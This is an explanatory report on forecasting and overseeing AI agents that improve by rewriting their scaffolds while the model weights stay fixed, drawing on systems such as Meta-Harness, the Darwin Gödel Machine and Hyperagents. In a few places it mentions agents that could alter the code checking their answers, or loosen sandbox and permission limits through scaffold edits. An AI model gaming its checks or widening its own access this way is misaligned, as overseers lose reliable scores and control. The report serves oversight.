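# Forecasting and governing AI agents that improve without a new model release

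## What an agent scaffold is, and why forecasts and rules follow model releases

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. A language model by itself turns text into more text. The software runs commands, searches the web, edits files and keeps notes, and it passes the results back to the model so it can continue. Engineers can rewrite that software at any time, and some agents can now rewrite parts of it themselves. So an agent may become better at a task, or more dangerous, without a new model release.

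That complicates forecasting and overseeing such agents, because the usual methods focus on models. Forecasters plot models' capability against their release dates. Safety testers examine models before release, and laws single out the models trained with the most computation.

### Model, scaffold and system

A *model* is a trained neural network. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they settle which model it is: new weights make a different model, and the same weights make the same one, however differently it behaves in different products. The *scaffold* is everything else that goes into the agent: prompts (its standing instructions), memory, tools, workflow and control code. Model and scaffold together make the *system*, which is what people use and what testers can test. In symbols:

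S = (M, H)

with M for the model and H for the scaffold. The H stands for "harness", the word that many papers of 2026 prefer. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, write the pair this way to ask what happens when someone revises H and keeps M fixed. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, use other letters for the same split and divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing or safety constraints.

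The terms are recent and still loosely defined. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" spread in early 2026 through V. Trivedy's engineering posts for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites an example from the documentation of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) notes that the formula leaves both of its terms undefined, but compares it to Newton's F = ma, which is still useful. The formula separates two ways to improve an agent: train the model further, or leave its weights alone and change what surrounds them. A *fixed-weight gain* is a rise in the system's measured performance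 while the weights stay the same.

Some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble before a run and "harness" for the code that executes it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) drops that distinction because a running agent keeps reassembling its prompts and tool lists. This report uses "scaffold" for both. The paper lists eight components of the scaffold, including the sandbox, which limits the files and networks that the agent's code can reach, and the permission rules, which determine which actions need a person's approval. An edit to the scaffold can therefore loosen the limits on an agent as well as raise its scores.

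M and H are not completely separate either. Developers train some models together with a particular scaffold, as Gertler and colleagues point out, so a model may do worse in a scaffold it wasn't trained with.

### One task, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before sending anything to the model, the scaffold builds a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do on the user's machine, any instructions the user has left in files, the current folder, and finally the request.

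The model then generates text, which either answers the user or contains a tool call, a structured request for the scaffold to do something. In Bolin's example, the tool call is a shell command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything to the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. If the prompt grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold replaces the conversation with a condensed version and continues.

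The model keeps nothing between one call and the next. All the continuity comes from the scaffold, which resends the record each time.

A scaffold can carry a record from one task to another in much the same way. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a scaffold whose opening prompt includes memory kept from earlier sessions. AI Engineer's notes on a talk at its European conference (2026) describe a version for long programming jobs, such as building a copy of the messaging program Slack. The first session turns the request into a progress file and a list of features that marks which ones pass their tests. Every later session begins by finding its folder and reading the progress so far. The engineers kept the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it than a plain text document.

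Suppose an agent ends its first session by saving a note that one test fails unless the database is running. The next session starts with that note in the prompt, so the agent doesn't spend time rediscovering the problem. Its weights haven't changed, and it does better on this project only because a line of text was added to H.

### How the release became the unit

A *release* is the moment a developer makes a new or updated model available under its own name or version. Releases matter because of a routine that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarizes in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Training sets the model's weights, and freezing stops them from changing. Evaluators then test the frozen model, and the developer deploys that same model to users, whose conversations do not alter it.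 The developer may train a new version on their feedback, but that version goes through its own evaluation before anyone uses it. Freezing gives the evaluation its value, because results from before the release continue to describe the model in use until the next version arrives.

Money and industry structure also tied forecasts and rules to model releases. Training a leading model takes so many resources that only a few companies do it, and Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe how those companies became the main site of safety work and the main target of regulation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains how this helped regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, both of which a government can track. Regulators can also use scaling laws,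 the measured relationships between computation, data and model performance, to predict roughly what a run will produce. They could place duties on a few rich firms and leave ordinary users alone. A release also has a name and a date, so a test report and a legal notice can both refer to it.

A typical chart of AI progress plots each model by its release date, and the forecaster draws a trend through the points. Policymakers have instead based rules on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, had a similar threshold of 10^26. Caputo pointed out that same month that such a threshold is a good proxy for capability only as long as training scale drives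 capability.

Each dot on such a chart also depends on a choice of scaffold, which the chart doesn't show. Gertler and colleagues recount that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming problems, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. Both scores would appear at the same release date on the horizontal axis, despite the tenfold difference.

Pairs like this tend to be the striking ones, though, and some rest on very little data. On SWE-Bench Mobile, which has 50 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one task (2%) in one coding scaffold and six (12%) in another. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fits a statistical model to the scores of many pairings of model and scaffold on a range of benchmarks, and finds the spread between models 5.2 times as large as the spread between scaffolds. This is a good reason to keep watching model releases. But the figure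 describes a scaffold's average effect across all the benchmarks. The statistical model has no term for how well a scaffold suits a particular model or kind of task, so it doesn't separately measure the effect of tuning a scaffold to a particular job.

Evaluators try to account for the scaffold through *elicitation*, which means trying better prompts, more tools and more attempts to bring out the most a model can do. In the notation above, they hold M fixed and look for a strong H, so that a poor scaffold doesn't make the model look less capable than it is. Goemans and colleagues doubt that a developer can complete this search before release, because it cannot foresee everything that others will build on the model. Kim and colleagues use "elicitation" more narrowly, for a revised scaffold that makes success more reliable on tasks the agent could already solve occasionally. They use "expansion"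 when the revised scaffold lets the agent solve new tasks.

### Gains without a better model

An improvement that does not come from a better base model is, in the terms of Goemans and colleagues, a *non-model gain*. They name three kinds:

- *Inference gain* comes from more computation while the model is answering, for example longer reasoning or many attempts in place of one. Researchers call this computation test-time compute.
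- *Systems gain* comes from a better scaffold. The authors also count extra training for a narrow use, which does change the weights, so their term is somewhat wider than fixed-weight gain.
- *Asset gain* comes from restricted material that the developer's own testers lacked, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

This report is about gains from changing the scaffold, especially when the agent makes the change itself. These gains are hard to separate from gains that come from using more computation. In one comparison that Gertler and colleagues cite, a model working as a single agent took 20 minutes and $9 to produce a broken computer game. The same model, with the same prompt, took 6 hours and $200 to produce a working game in a scaffold that ran several agents. The second scaffold may well have been better designed, but the run also cost more than twenty times as much.

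### Four changes that look alike from outside

Suppose an agent fails at a task in March and succeeds at it in June. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) attributes such a change to a different model, a different scaffold, or both. Someone who sees only the agent's output often cannot tell which changed, and the common explanations call for quite different responses.

| Change | Model (M) | Scaffold (H) | Who makes it | What an outsider sees |
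|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent model update | New weights | Same | The developer | The same name as before |
| Better scaffold from engineers | Same | New | The developer, or anyone who builds on the model | Perhaps a new version of the product |
| Agent's rewrite of its own scaffold | Same | New | The agent | Nothing, unless the system keeps a log |
| Retraining | New weights | Same | The developer, or an automatic process that trains on the agent's experience | A new model version, if the developer announces one |

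A silent update is usually unannounced retraining. It has its own row because a tester who sees better scores under an unchanged model name may wrongly credit the scaffold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that outsiders know little about how often developers update their deployed models. The tester may not control all of the scaffold either. With Codex, as Bolin explains, OpenAI's server arranges the final prompt and controls one of the messages in it, so freezing the software on the tester's own machine does not freeze all of H.

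Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a case in which engineers changed an agent's scaffold but not the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared the limit of the text it could take in at once, so the engineers added "context resets" to the scaffold. Anthropic presents the example as a warning, because such a fix assumes that a model cannot do something, and that assumption can become outdated when a stronger model arrives.

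An agent that rewrites its own scaffold changes the same part of the system that an engineer would. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes these agents from older systems by who directs the changes. Human engineers choose the data and schedule the updates for older systems, whereas a self-evolving agent keeps learning from its own experience. This matters for oversight because an engineer's change passes through a team that can review it, while an agent with access to its own tools and settings can alter them in the middle of a job. Ren and colleagues add that a change must outlast the task to count as self-improvement, which excludes temporary working notes.

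People and agents can both contribute to a scaffold's design. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), people designed a search in which a coding agent inspects earlier scaffolds and the logs of their runs, then writes new scaffold code around a fixed model. This is close to self-modification, but not quite the same, because the agent runs on a different scaffold from the one it writes.

Retraining is harder to undo than any scaffold change. Ren and colleagues describe retraining as slower and more expensive, with stable effects across many tasks, and scaffold changes as quick and easier to reverse. If an agent has picked up something harmful from a stored document, someone can delete the document. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative knows of no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. It also judged in January 2026 that models whose weights keep changing while they serve the public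 were not yet deployed at scale among the most advanced systems.

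## Find out how the agent changes itself

An outsider usually can't see an agent rewrite its own scaffold, so an overseer has to learn how the rewriting works. Published systems differ mostly in how much they may edit. Some only add notes to a file that later runs read. Others write new tools, replace the code they run on, or change the procedure they use to revise themselves. Nearly all follow a version of the same loop.

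### The loop they share

```
Given: a fixed model M, a scaffold H, a set of tasks

Repeat:
  1. RUN       the system (M, H) on some tasks
  2. RECORD    its prompts, tool calls, outputs and results
  3. DIAGNOSE  what went wrong, and why
  4. PROPOSE   an edit to H, which gives H'
  5. TEST      the system (M, H') on tasks
  6. KEEP      H' for later rounds, or DISCARD it
```

The loop never touches M. *Meta-Harness* writes the goal of such a search as

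H* = argmax_H E[ r(τ, x) ]

where x is a task, τ (tau) is the record of one run of the model inside the scaffold H, and r is the score for that run. H* is the scaffold with the highest average score. No search gets anywhere near all possible scaffolds, of course: a typical Meta-Harness run tries about 60.

Steps 5 and 6 matter most for oversight, because they determine whether an edit has to pass a test before it affects later work.

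| What the agent may edit | What it stores | What signal decides | Who or what approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | Lessons, or a revised prompt | Results of earlier attempts | For memory, often the model itself; for an optimised prompt, a test score |
| Tools and skills | Code or written procedures for reuse | Whether they help with the work | The agent that wrote them, unless a test follows |
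| Scaffold code | Successive versions, with scores and logs | Score on a set of search tasks | A fixed program that compares scores |
| Its own source code | An archive of working versions | Benchmark score, and whether the agent can still edit code | A fixed program |
| The improvement procedure | An archive of versions, each with its own way of making edits | Benchmark score | A fixed program that the agent cannot edit |

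People still choose the tasks, the budget and the sandbox in these systems. They rarely approve edits one at a time.

### Memory and instructions

The smallest edit an agent can make to itself is a line of text. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025), an agent builds up a written playbook that it reads on later tasks. The agent attempts tasks, draws lessons from them, and works those lessons into the playbook, a workflow that *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) summarises as generation, reflection and curation. In a workflow like this, a lesson can enter the playbook without being tested individually.

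Two other research groups have run ACE as a baseline for their own methods, with modest results. In *Meta-Harness*, a fixed model sorted texts into categories, for example predicting a criminal charge from a case description. It averaged 27.4% accuracy with no help and 40.9% with ACE. But it also reached 40.8% when the researchers pasted all the labelled examples into the prompt, which took about a quarter as much text as ACE did. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added ACE to a bare coding agent and tested it on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agent solved 69.7% of them without ACE and 68.9% with it.

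A prompt optimiser also edits text, but it tests the text before adopting it. *GEPA* (2025) samples records of a system's runs, uses a language model to diagnose problems in ordinary language, then proposes new prompts and tests them. It works from a *Pareto frontier*, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on every count, rather than from only the prompt with the best average. It combines lessons from prompts that are good at different things.

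Improving an agent's prompts can take far fewer attempts than training. GEPA, a prompt optimiser, scored higher than GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that used 24,000 runs of the task. It also beat an earlier prompt optimiser by 12% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. It did less well when *Meta-Harness* used it to improve a whole scaffold for text classification. The typical candidate it produced scored 32.6%, against 34.0% for independent attempts with no search. GEPA was built for prompts, so this result is better evidence of the limits of prompt-style feedback than of how well GEPA optimises prompts.

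*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* describes a system that evolves both an agent's playbook and the written skills that tell the agent how to build it. So a file that looks like plain memory may come from a procedure that is also changing. The texts the system produces range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), depending on the task.

### Tools and skills

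An agent that can write files can also write code for itself to use later. The coding agent that Zhang, Hu and colleagues built for *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) gives itself a new ability by adding a Python file to a folder called "tools". Each file defines one tool with two functions. One returns the tool's name, a description and the inputs it accepts, so that the model can find and call the tool. The other does the work and returns text.

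Live-SWE-agent, which Ren and colleagues describe as the first software agent to evolve continuously while it works, mainly changes its tools. It writes a tool in the middle of solving a software problem, when the problem seems to need one, and first tests the tool by using it on that problem. This leaves no natural pause for a benchmark. The tool affects later tasks only if the scaffold saves it and lists it as available for those tasks.

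A skill can also be a written procedure instead of a program. Lin and colleagues give their system a few starting skills, which an agent extracts from the framework's source code and public material on coding agents. From the second round on, another agent may refine or remove even these skills, depending on the test results.

Two deployed coding products already have places for this kind of text. Codex CLI, the agent in Bolin's walkthrough, loads the user's instruction files into its prompt. Anthropic's Claude Code can follow a skill, and *Meta-Harness* uses one to specify where to put new scaffolds, how to inspect old ones, and which files the agent may not modify. People wrote the text in both examples, but editing files is a coding agent's job. If an installation also lets the agent write to its own instruction or skill files, the agent has the parts it needs for a memory loop.

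### Scaffold code

*Meta-Harness* extends the editable part to a whole program. Each scaffold in its experiments is a single Python file that controls prompts, information retrieval, memory and the order of steps. The editor, or "proposer", is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The scaffold itself often runs a different model.

Every scaffold the search has tried gets a folder with its source code, scores and the full record of its runs. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, far too much for the proposer to read at once, so it searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools and opens what looks relevant. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. The proposer then writes one or more new scaffolds and is free to build on any earlier one. A fixed program checks that each new scaffold runs, scores it on the search tasks and saves the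 results.

The raw records turn out to matter a great deal. On the text-classification task, the researchers gave the proposer less and less to work with:

| What the proposer could read | Typical scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries of the runs | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Summaries hardly helped. In the coding experiment, the records also let the proposer work out why its edits were failing. Its first two candidates each combined a structural fix with a rewritten prompt, and both scored worse than the scaffold they were based on. The proposer guessed that the shared prompt change was to blame and tested the structural fixes separately. After more setbacks, it switched to a safer change that added to the existing code without altering it, and this produced the best candidate in the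 run.

At the end of a run, a fixed program returns the Pareto frontier, in this case the scaffolds that no other scaffold beats on both accuracy and the amount of text used. The scaffold chosen for text classification reached 48.6% on test data that the proposer had never seen, using less than a quarter as much text as ACE. On Terminal-Bench 2, the search produced a scaffold that solved 76.4% of tasks with Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for the stronger of the two hand-built scaffolds it started from, although the team searched and scored on the same 89 tasks. A run takes a few hours, so a system can complete many runs between model releases.

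What "keep or discard" means depends on small details of the setup. *HERO* (2026), from another group, ran Meta-Harness for 4 to 11 rounds, with GPT-5 proposing three new scaffolds per round. It kept the initial scaffold if no candidate beat it.

Lin and colleagues give the editor more structure by splitting the scaffold into seven kinds of file: system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools), skills, sub-agent settings, and long-term memory. The scaffold starts with one tool, which runs shell commands, and no middleware, skills or sub-agents. The researchers kept it this bare so that later gains would come from the loop rather than the starting point.

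One round goes like this:

1. The coding agent attempts every task at least twice.
2. A program compares the results with what the previous round's edits were supposed to achieve, and reverses the edits that failed.
3. A debugging agent reads the records and writes a report on each task, plus an overview.
4. An editing agent reads the reports and changes the scaffold's files. For each edit it records the evidence of failure, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
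5. The system saves everything as a new version, which someone can later compare with the old one file by file.

All three agents run on GPT-5.4, so the gains don't come from a stronger model's knowledge. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's hand-built Codex scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that weren't used in the search, the evolved scaffold scored barely higher than the starting one (75.6% against 75.2%) but used 12% fewer tokens.

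The written predictions are the most useful part for an overseer, because each edit comes with a claim that can be checked in the next round. Lin and colleagues found that the predictions were reliable about which tasks an edit would fix but "blind to regressions", the tasks it would break. Someone reading the edit log would therefore get very little warning of the harm an edit might do.

They also found that the new tools, middleware and memory each improved the starting agent when added alone, while the new system prompt made it worse. The parts interfered with each other. With only the new memory added, the agent beat Codex on the hardest tasks, but the complete evolved scaffold did slightly worse than Codex on them.

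In both systems, the program that proposes edits is separate from the scaffold it edits. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), or HASE, removes that separation by letting its agent work on the task or edit its scaffold as ordinary actions within one process. HASE also trains the model, so its gains are not fixed-weight gains. It also studies repairs to the evaluation code. An agent that can change how its answers are checked may raise its score without getting better at the task, so its overseer needs a second check that the agent can't access.

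### The agent's own source code

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, could rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the change would raise its expected performance. Nobody can supply such proofs for a real AI system. Even an obviously sensible change, such as adding a testing tool, might make a particular model perform worse.

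Two 2025 projects replaced the proof with a test. In the simpler one, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* by Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, a single agent solves coding problems and edits its own codebase. Zhang and colleagues classify it as hill climbing, which means that it always builds on the best version so far. Hill climbing can get stuck, because some improvements can only be reached through a version that scores worse.

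The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built, avoids this by keeping an archive of earlier agents. It starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. The agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet while it edits itself. The process runs for 80 rounds, each producing one new agent.

The first step is to choose a parent from the archive. Every agent with a score below 100% has some chance, and the probability depends on its score and on how many working "children" it already has:

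s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

h = 1 / (1 + n)

p = s·h / (sum of s·h over the archive)

Here α is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first term increases with α, and the second decreases as n grows, which gives more weight to agents the search has built on less. For example, an agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has none gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

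A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses the problem. It reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed and the test results, then picks one general improvement and describes it as a request to a software engineer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. Because o1 also sees the benchmark's private tests, which the agent never sees while solving tasks, answers could have leaked into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

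The child then takes the benchmark in stages. The first 10 tasks test whether it can still edit code, and if it can, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, only strong candidates continue, to a total of 200 tasks. A child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run passed that check, so almost half of the self-edits produced an agent that couldn't run or couldn't edit code.

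Over the 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned to view selected lines and replace exact pieces of text. It had also learned to try a problem several times and use another model call to choose the best answer. Some of the gain therefore came from extra computation, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and an estimated $22,000.

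The researchers also switched off parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the archive, every edit built on the latest working version, and the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%. When the system kept the archive but always branched from the best agent, as in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, it reached 39.7%. When it kept the archive but the original agent made all the edits, it reached 39.0%. That last version doesn't improve its own ability to improve, yet it achieved 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain. Most of the gain therefore came from trying many edits, testing them and keeping a varied stock of results, while self-improvement in the strict sense added the other 11 points.

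For anyone who forecasts from model releases, the transfer results matter more. Zhang and colleagues took the finished agents and put different models inside them:

| Evolved on | Model put in afterwards | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
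| Polyglot, with o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked no better than its predecessor in the starting scaffold but far better in the evolved one. An improved scaffold can therefore already exist when a new model is released, so that both improvements appear on the same day. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold gave the new models only about one extra point, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of general improvement. The agents' gains did transfer between benchmarks to some extent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, and the agent evolved on Polyglot gained 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

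Researchers have since studied how to choose the parent. According to Ren and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, not just the agent's own score.

### The improvement procedure itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the step that turns a failed task into a request for improvement. People wrote that step for coding. The design also assumes that as an agent gets better at its tasks, it gets better at editing itself. That is plausible for a coding agent, since both are programming, but an agent that improves at writing poetry doesn't become a better programmer.

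*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. (Jenny Zhang is the first author of both papers.) A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the program. Since the meta agent is part of the program, it can edit itself. The meta agent's initial instruction is little more than to modify any part of the codebase. It also gets the location of earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds left. The archive and parent selection work much as before.

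The system can change how it looks for improvements, but not what counts as an improvement. It cannot change the model, the task data, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

On coding, the hyperagents did about as well as the older system. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, where the Darwin Gödel Machine had gone from 0.142 to 0.307. The new ground was in two other areas. In paper review, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the scoring rule that trains a simulated four-legged robot. These are median scores from five runs, on test tasks that the agents never saw during the search:

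| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each area | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the original meta agent making all edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement. The task is a choice between accept and reject, so guessing would score well above zero. The starting agent scored zero because the evaluator couldn't read the format of its answers, so part of the early gain came from learning the format, as Zhang and colleagues state. A better comparison is the 0.630 scored by an existing hand-built reviewer. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant in either area. Still, the experiment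 supports the claim that an editable meta agent can match the adaptation that engineers would otherwise do by hand for each new area.

The paper's boldest claim is that the agents got better at improving. To test it, Zhang and colleagues define a measure called improvement@k:

imp@k = (test score of the best of k new task agents) − (test score of the starting task agent)

In this test, a frozen meta agent produced 50 new task agents, and the best one was chosen by its score on separate validation tasks. The agents had to grade solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was new to all of them. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0, while hyperagents that had already evolved on paper review and robotics achieved 0.630. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave 0.620, and transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100, so the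 benefit came from the editing procedure.

That is good evidence of a skill that carries over, although the evolved hyperagents first scored 0.0 on the new subject, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the change of area. The hyperagents' experience also seems to speed up early improvement more than it raises the final score. When the meta agents kept evolving for 200 rounds, the experienced hyperagents ended at 0.640 and the fresh ones at 0.610, a difference that could be chance.

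The code shows what the evolved meta agents did differently. One had written a program to log every generation's score and calculate whether scores were rising or falling. It had also given itself a memory. In one entry, it noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. The system had no built-in memory loop, but the agent had permission to edit code and used it to add one. An agent with wide permissions can add any of the narrower loops for itself, so the rows of the table near the start of this section describe permissions rather than fixed types of agent.

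### Questions that identify the loop

These questions are for the developer or whoever runs the agent. The answers should come from files, permissions and logs, because a product description may omit the loop through which the agent changes itself.

1. What is different after a task ends? Compare the agent's files, databases and settings before and after a run. New text points to a memory loop, new callable code to a tool loop, and changed control code to something wider. Files alone may not be enough. Gödel Agent, another system that Ren and colleagues describe, uses "monkey patching", which replaces parts of a program while it is running and need not leave a changed file behind.

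2. Which program writes the edits, and can it edit itself? In Meta-Harness an outside agent does the editing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine the agent edits its own code at the request of a fixed diagnostic step, and in Hyperagents the agent can rewrite the editing procedure as well.

3. Does an edit have to pass a test before later tasks use it? If so, ask which tasks, how many, and whether anything in the loop can see the answers. If not, the model's own judgement is the approval.

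4. What happens to old versions? A system that keeps only the latest one has a single history to review. With an archive, a version that looked like a failure months ago can become the parent of the next one in use.

5. When does the loop run? A search that runs for 32 hours and then stops gives a finished scaffold that someone can test before people use it. A loop that runs during ordinary work has no such moment, unless the operator creates one.

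6. What can no edit reach? Lin and colleagues make the run records, the checking program and the model's settings read-only, which stops the editor from disabling the checks, swapping in another model or buying a better score with longer reasoning. A developer should be able to produce a list like that and show which permissions enforce it.

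## Decide whether a change counts as learning

Researchers use different names for the loop in which an agent writes to a store and reads from it later, and not all of them call it learning. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that builds up a library of skills around a frozen model, and calls this "deployment-time learning". *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) calls a similar arrangement "agentic memory" and contrasts it with "parametric learning", which changes the weights. Although the two papers agree on what happens inside the agent, the choice of word matters because people tend to expect a system that learns to keep changing after its release.

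### Three definitions

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* sets three criteria for a self-evolving agent. The agent's updates must depend on experience and address its own limitations. They must have a lasting effect on how it acts, which rules out simply following an instruction. The agent must also have some way to explore or start learning by itself. The survey applies these criteria loosely, including early forms, such as prompts revised after feedback, as "proto-evolution". It reserves "strong self-evolution" for agents that diagnose and reconfigure themselves without help.

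Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, are stricter, and require all three of their conditions at once:

- *Directed optimisation*: a signal of success or failure steers the changes.
- *Cross-session persistence*: the changes affect later sessions.
- *Autonomous control*: the agent decides when to change and what to change, and no person approves each step.

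Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as an operation on the whole system. With M for the model and H for the scaffold, their version for scaffold changes is

H_next = U( all versions of H so far, E(M, H, C) )

M_next = M

Here C is the set of tasks, and E is a run of the agent that produces a learning signal, such as a record of its errors. U is the rule that turns the signal into a lasting edit. U can draw on every earlier version, so it can also undo a change.

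All three definitions require the change to persist. They differ most over who controls it. Lin, Deng and colleagues require the agent to decide when to change. Ren and colleagues require only that the signal come from the agent's own runs, and they allow an outside program to apply it. The 2025 survey treats self-direction as a matter of degree.

They also differ over unselective storage. Lin, Deng and colleagues exclude an agent that saves everything, because nothing steers what it keeps, while Ren and colleagues have no such rule. Ren and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about learning within a single session. Their history of the field calls it "short-horizon self-improvement", but their formal definition excludes it.

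*Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026) requires more than any of them. It criticises agents that append notes or optimise prompts by fixed rules, because they treat evolution as "a storage or search problem". It calls for a separate agent that diagnoses failures, proposes edits, and can decide that no edit is worth making.

These definitions describe an ambitious kind of agent, but an overseer needs a broader definition. *System-level learning* is a lasting change in how a system behaves, caused by its own experience and stored anywhere in the system, not only in the weights. The change doesn't have to be an improvement, since an agent can also learn a bad habit. The agent doesn't have to decide when to learn, either. A person may supply feedback, but a change that a person writes is ordinary engineering rather than learning.

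| Case | *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* | Lin, Deng and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | System-level learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning within one session | No | No | No | No: nothing lasts |
| Retrieval from a fixed set of documents | No | No | No | No: the documents don't come from the agent's experience |
| Append-only log that later runs read | Doubtful | No | Yes, if it lasts | Yes, if it changes behaviour |
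| Curated memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt optimised on the agent's own runs | Yes, as an early form | Only if the agent controls the process | Yes | Yes |
| Tool the agent writes and saves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Workflow the agent rewrites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human engineer's fix | No | No | No | No |

Lin, Deng and colleagues classify most of these cases themselves, and many of the other entries come from applying the definitions. The append-only log is the hardest case to classify. It has no effect on later runs that never read it. If later runs read it, even a badly organised log may change what the agent does, and only an experiment can show whether it has.

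### The reset test

The experiment is to take away what the agent has accumulated and see what difference that makes:

L = score(M, H_now) − score(M, H_reset)

H_now is the scaffold in use. H_reset is the same scaffold without anything that came from the agent's experience. L is then what the system has learned, as measured on the chosen tasks.

1. Make two copies of the system and block both from saving anything new, so that the test itself doesn't teach them.
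2. In one copy, remove the memories, tools, prompt changes and code that came from experience. Keep any edits that engineers made in the meantime, or L will include their work.
3. Run both copies on the same tasks several times, with the same limits on computation.
4. Subtract the scores.

A positive L means the accumulated state helps, and a negative L means it does harm. An L of zero means the state made no measured difference on the tested tasks, but the agent may have learned something those tasks don't require. The test fails if the reset misses part of the state, such as a memory store on a supplier's server.

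Tu (2026), in *Externalise the Memory*, ran a very similar comparison. A model that handles both images and text guided a simulated robot arm towards a cube. It could consult written lessons and camera images that the same base model had saved from its own earlier attempts. Tu used a copy of the model with some extra training, kept its weights fixed, and ran 100 episodes with this store of memories and 100 without it. Each pair of episodes began from the same position, and the store was read-only.

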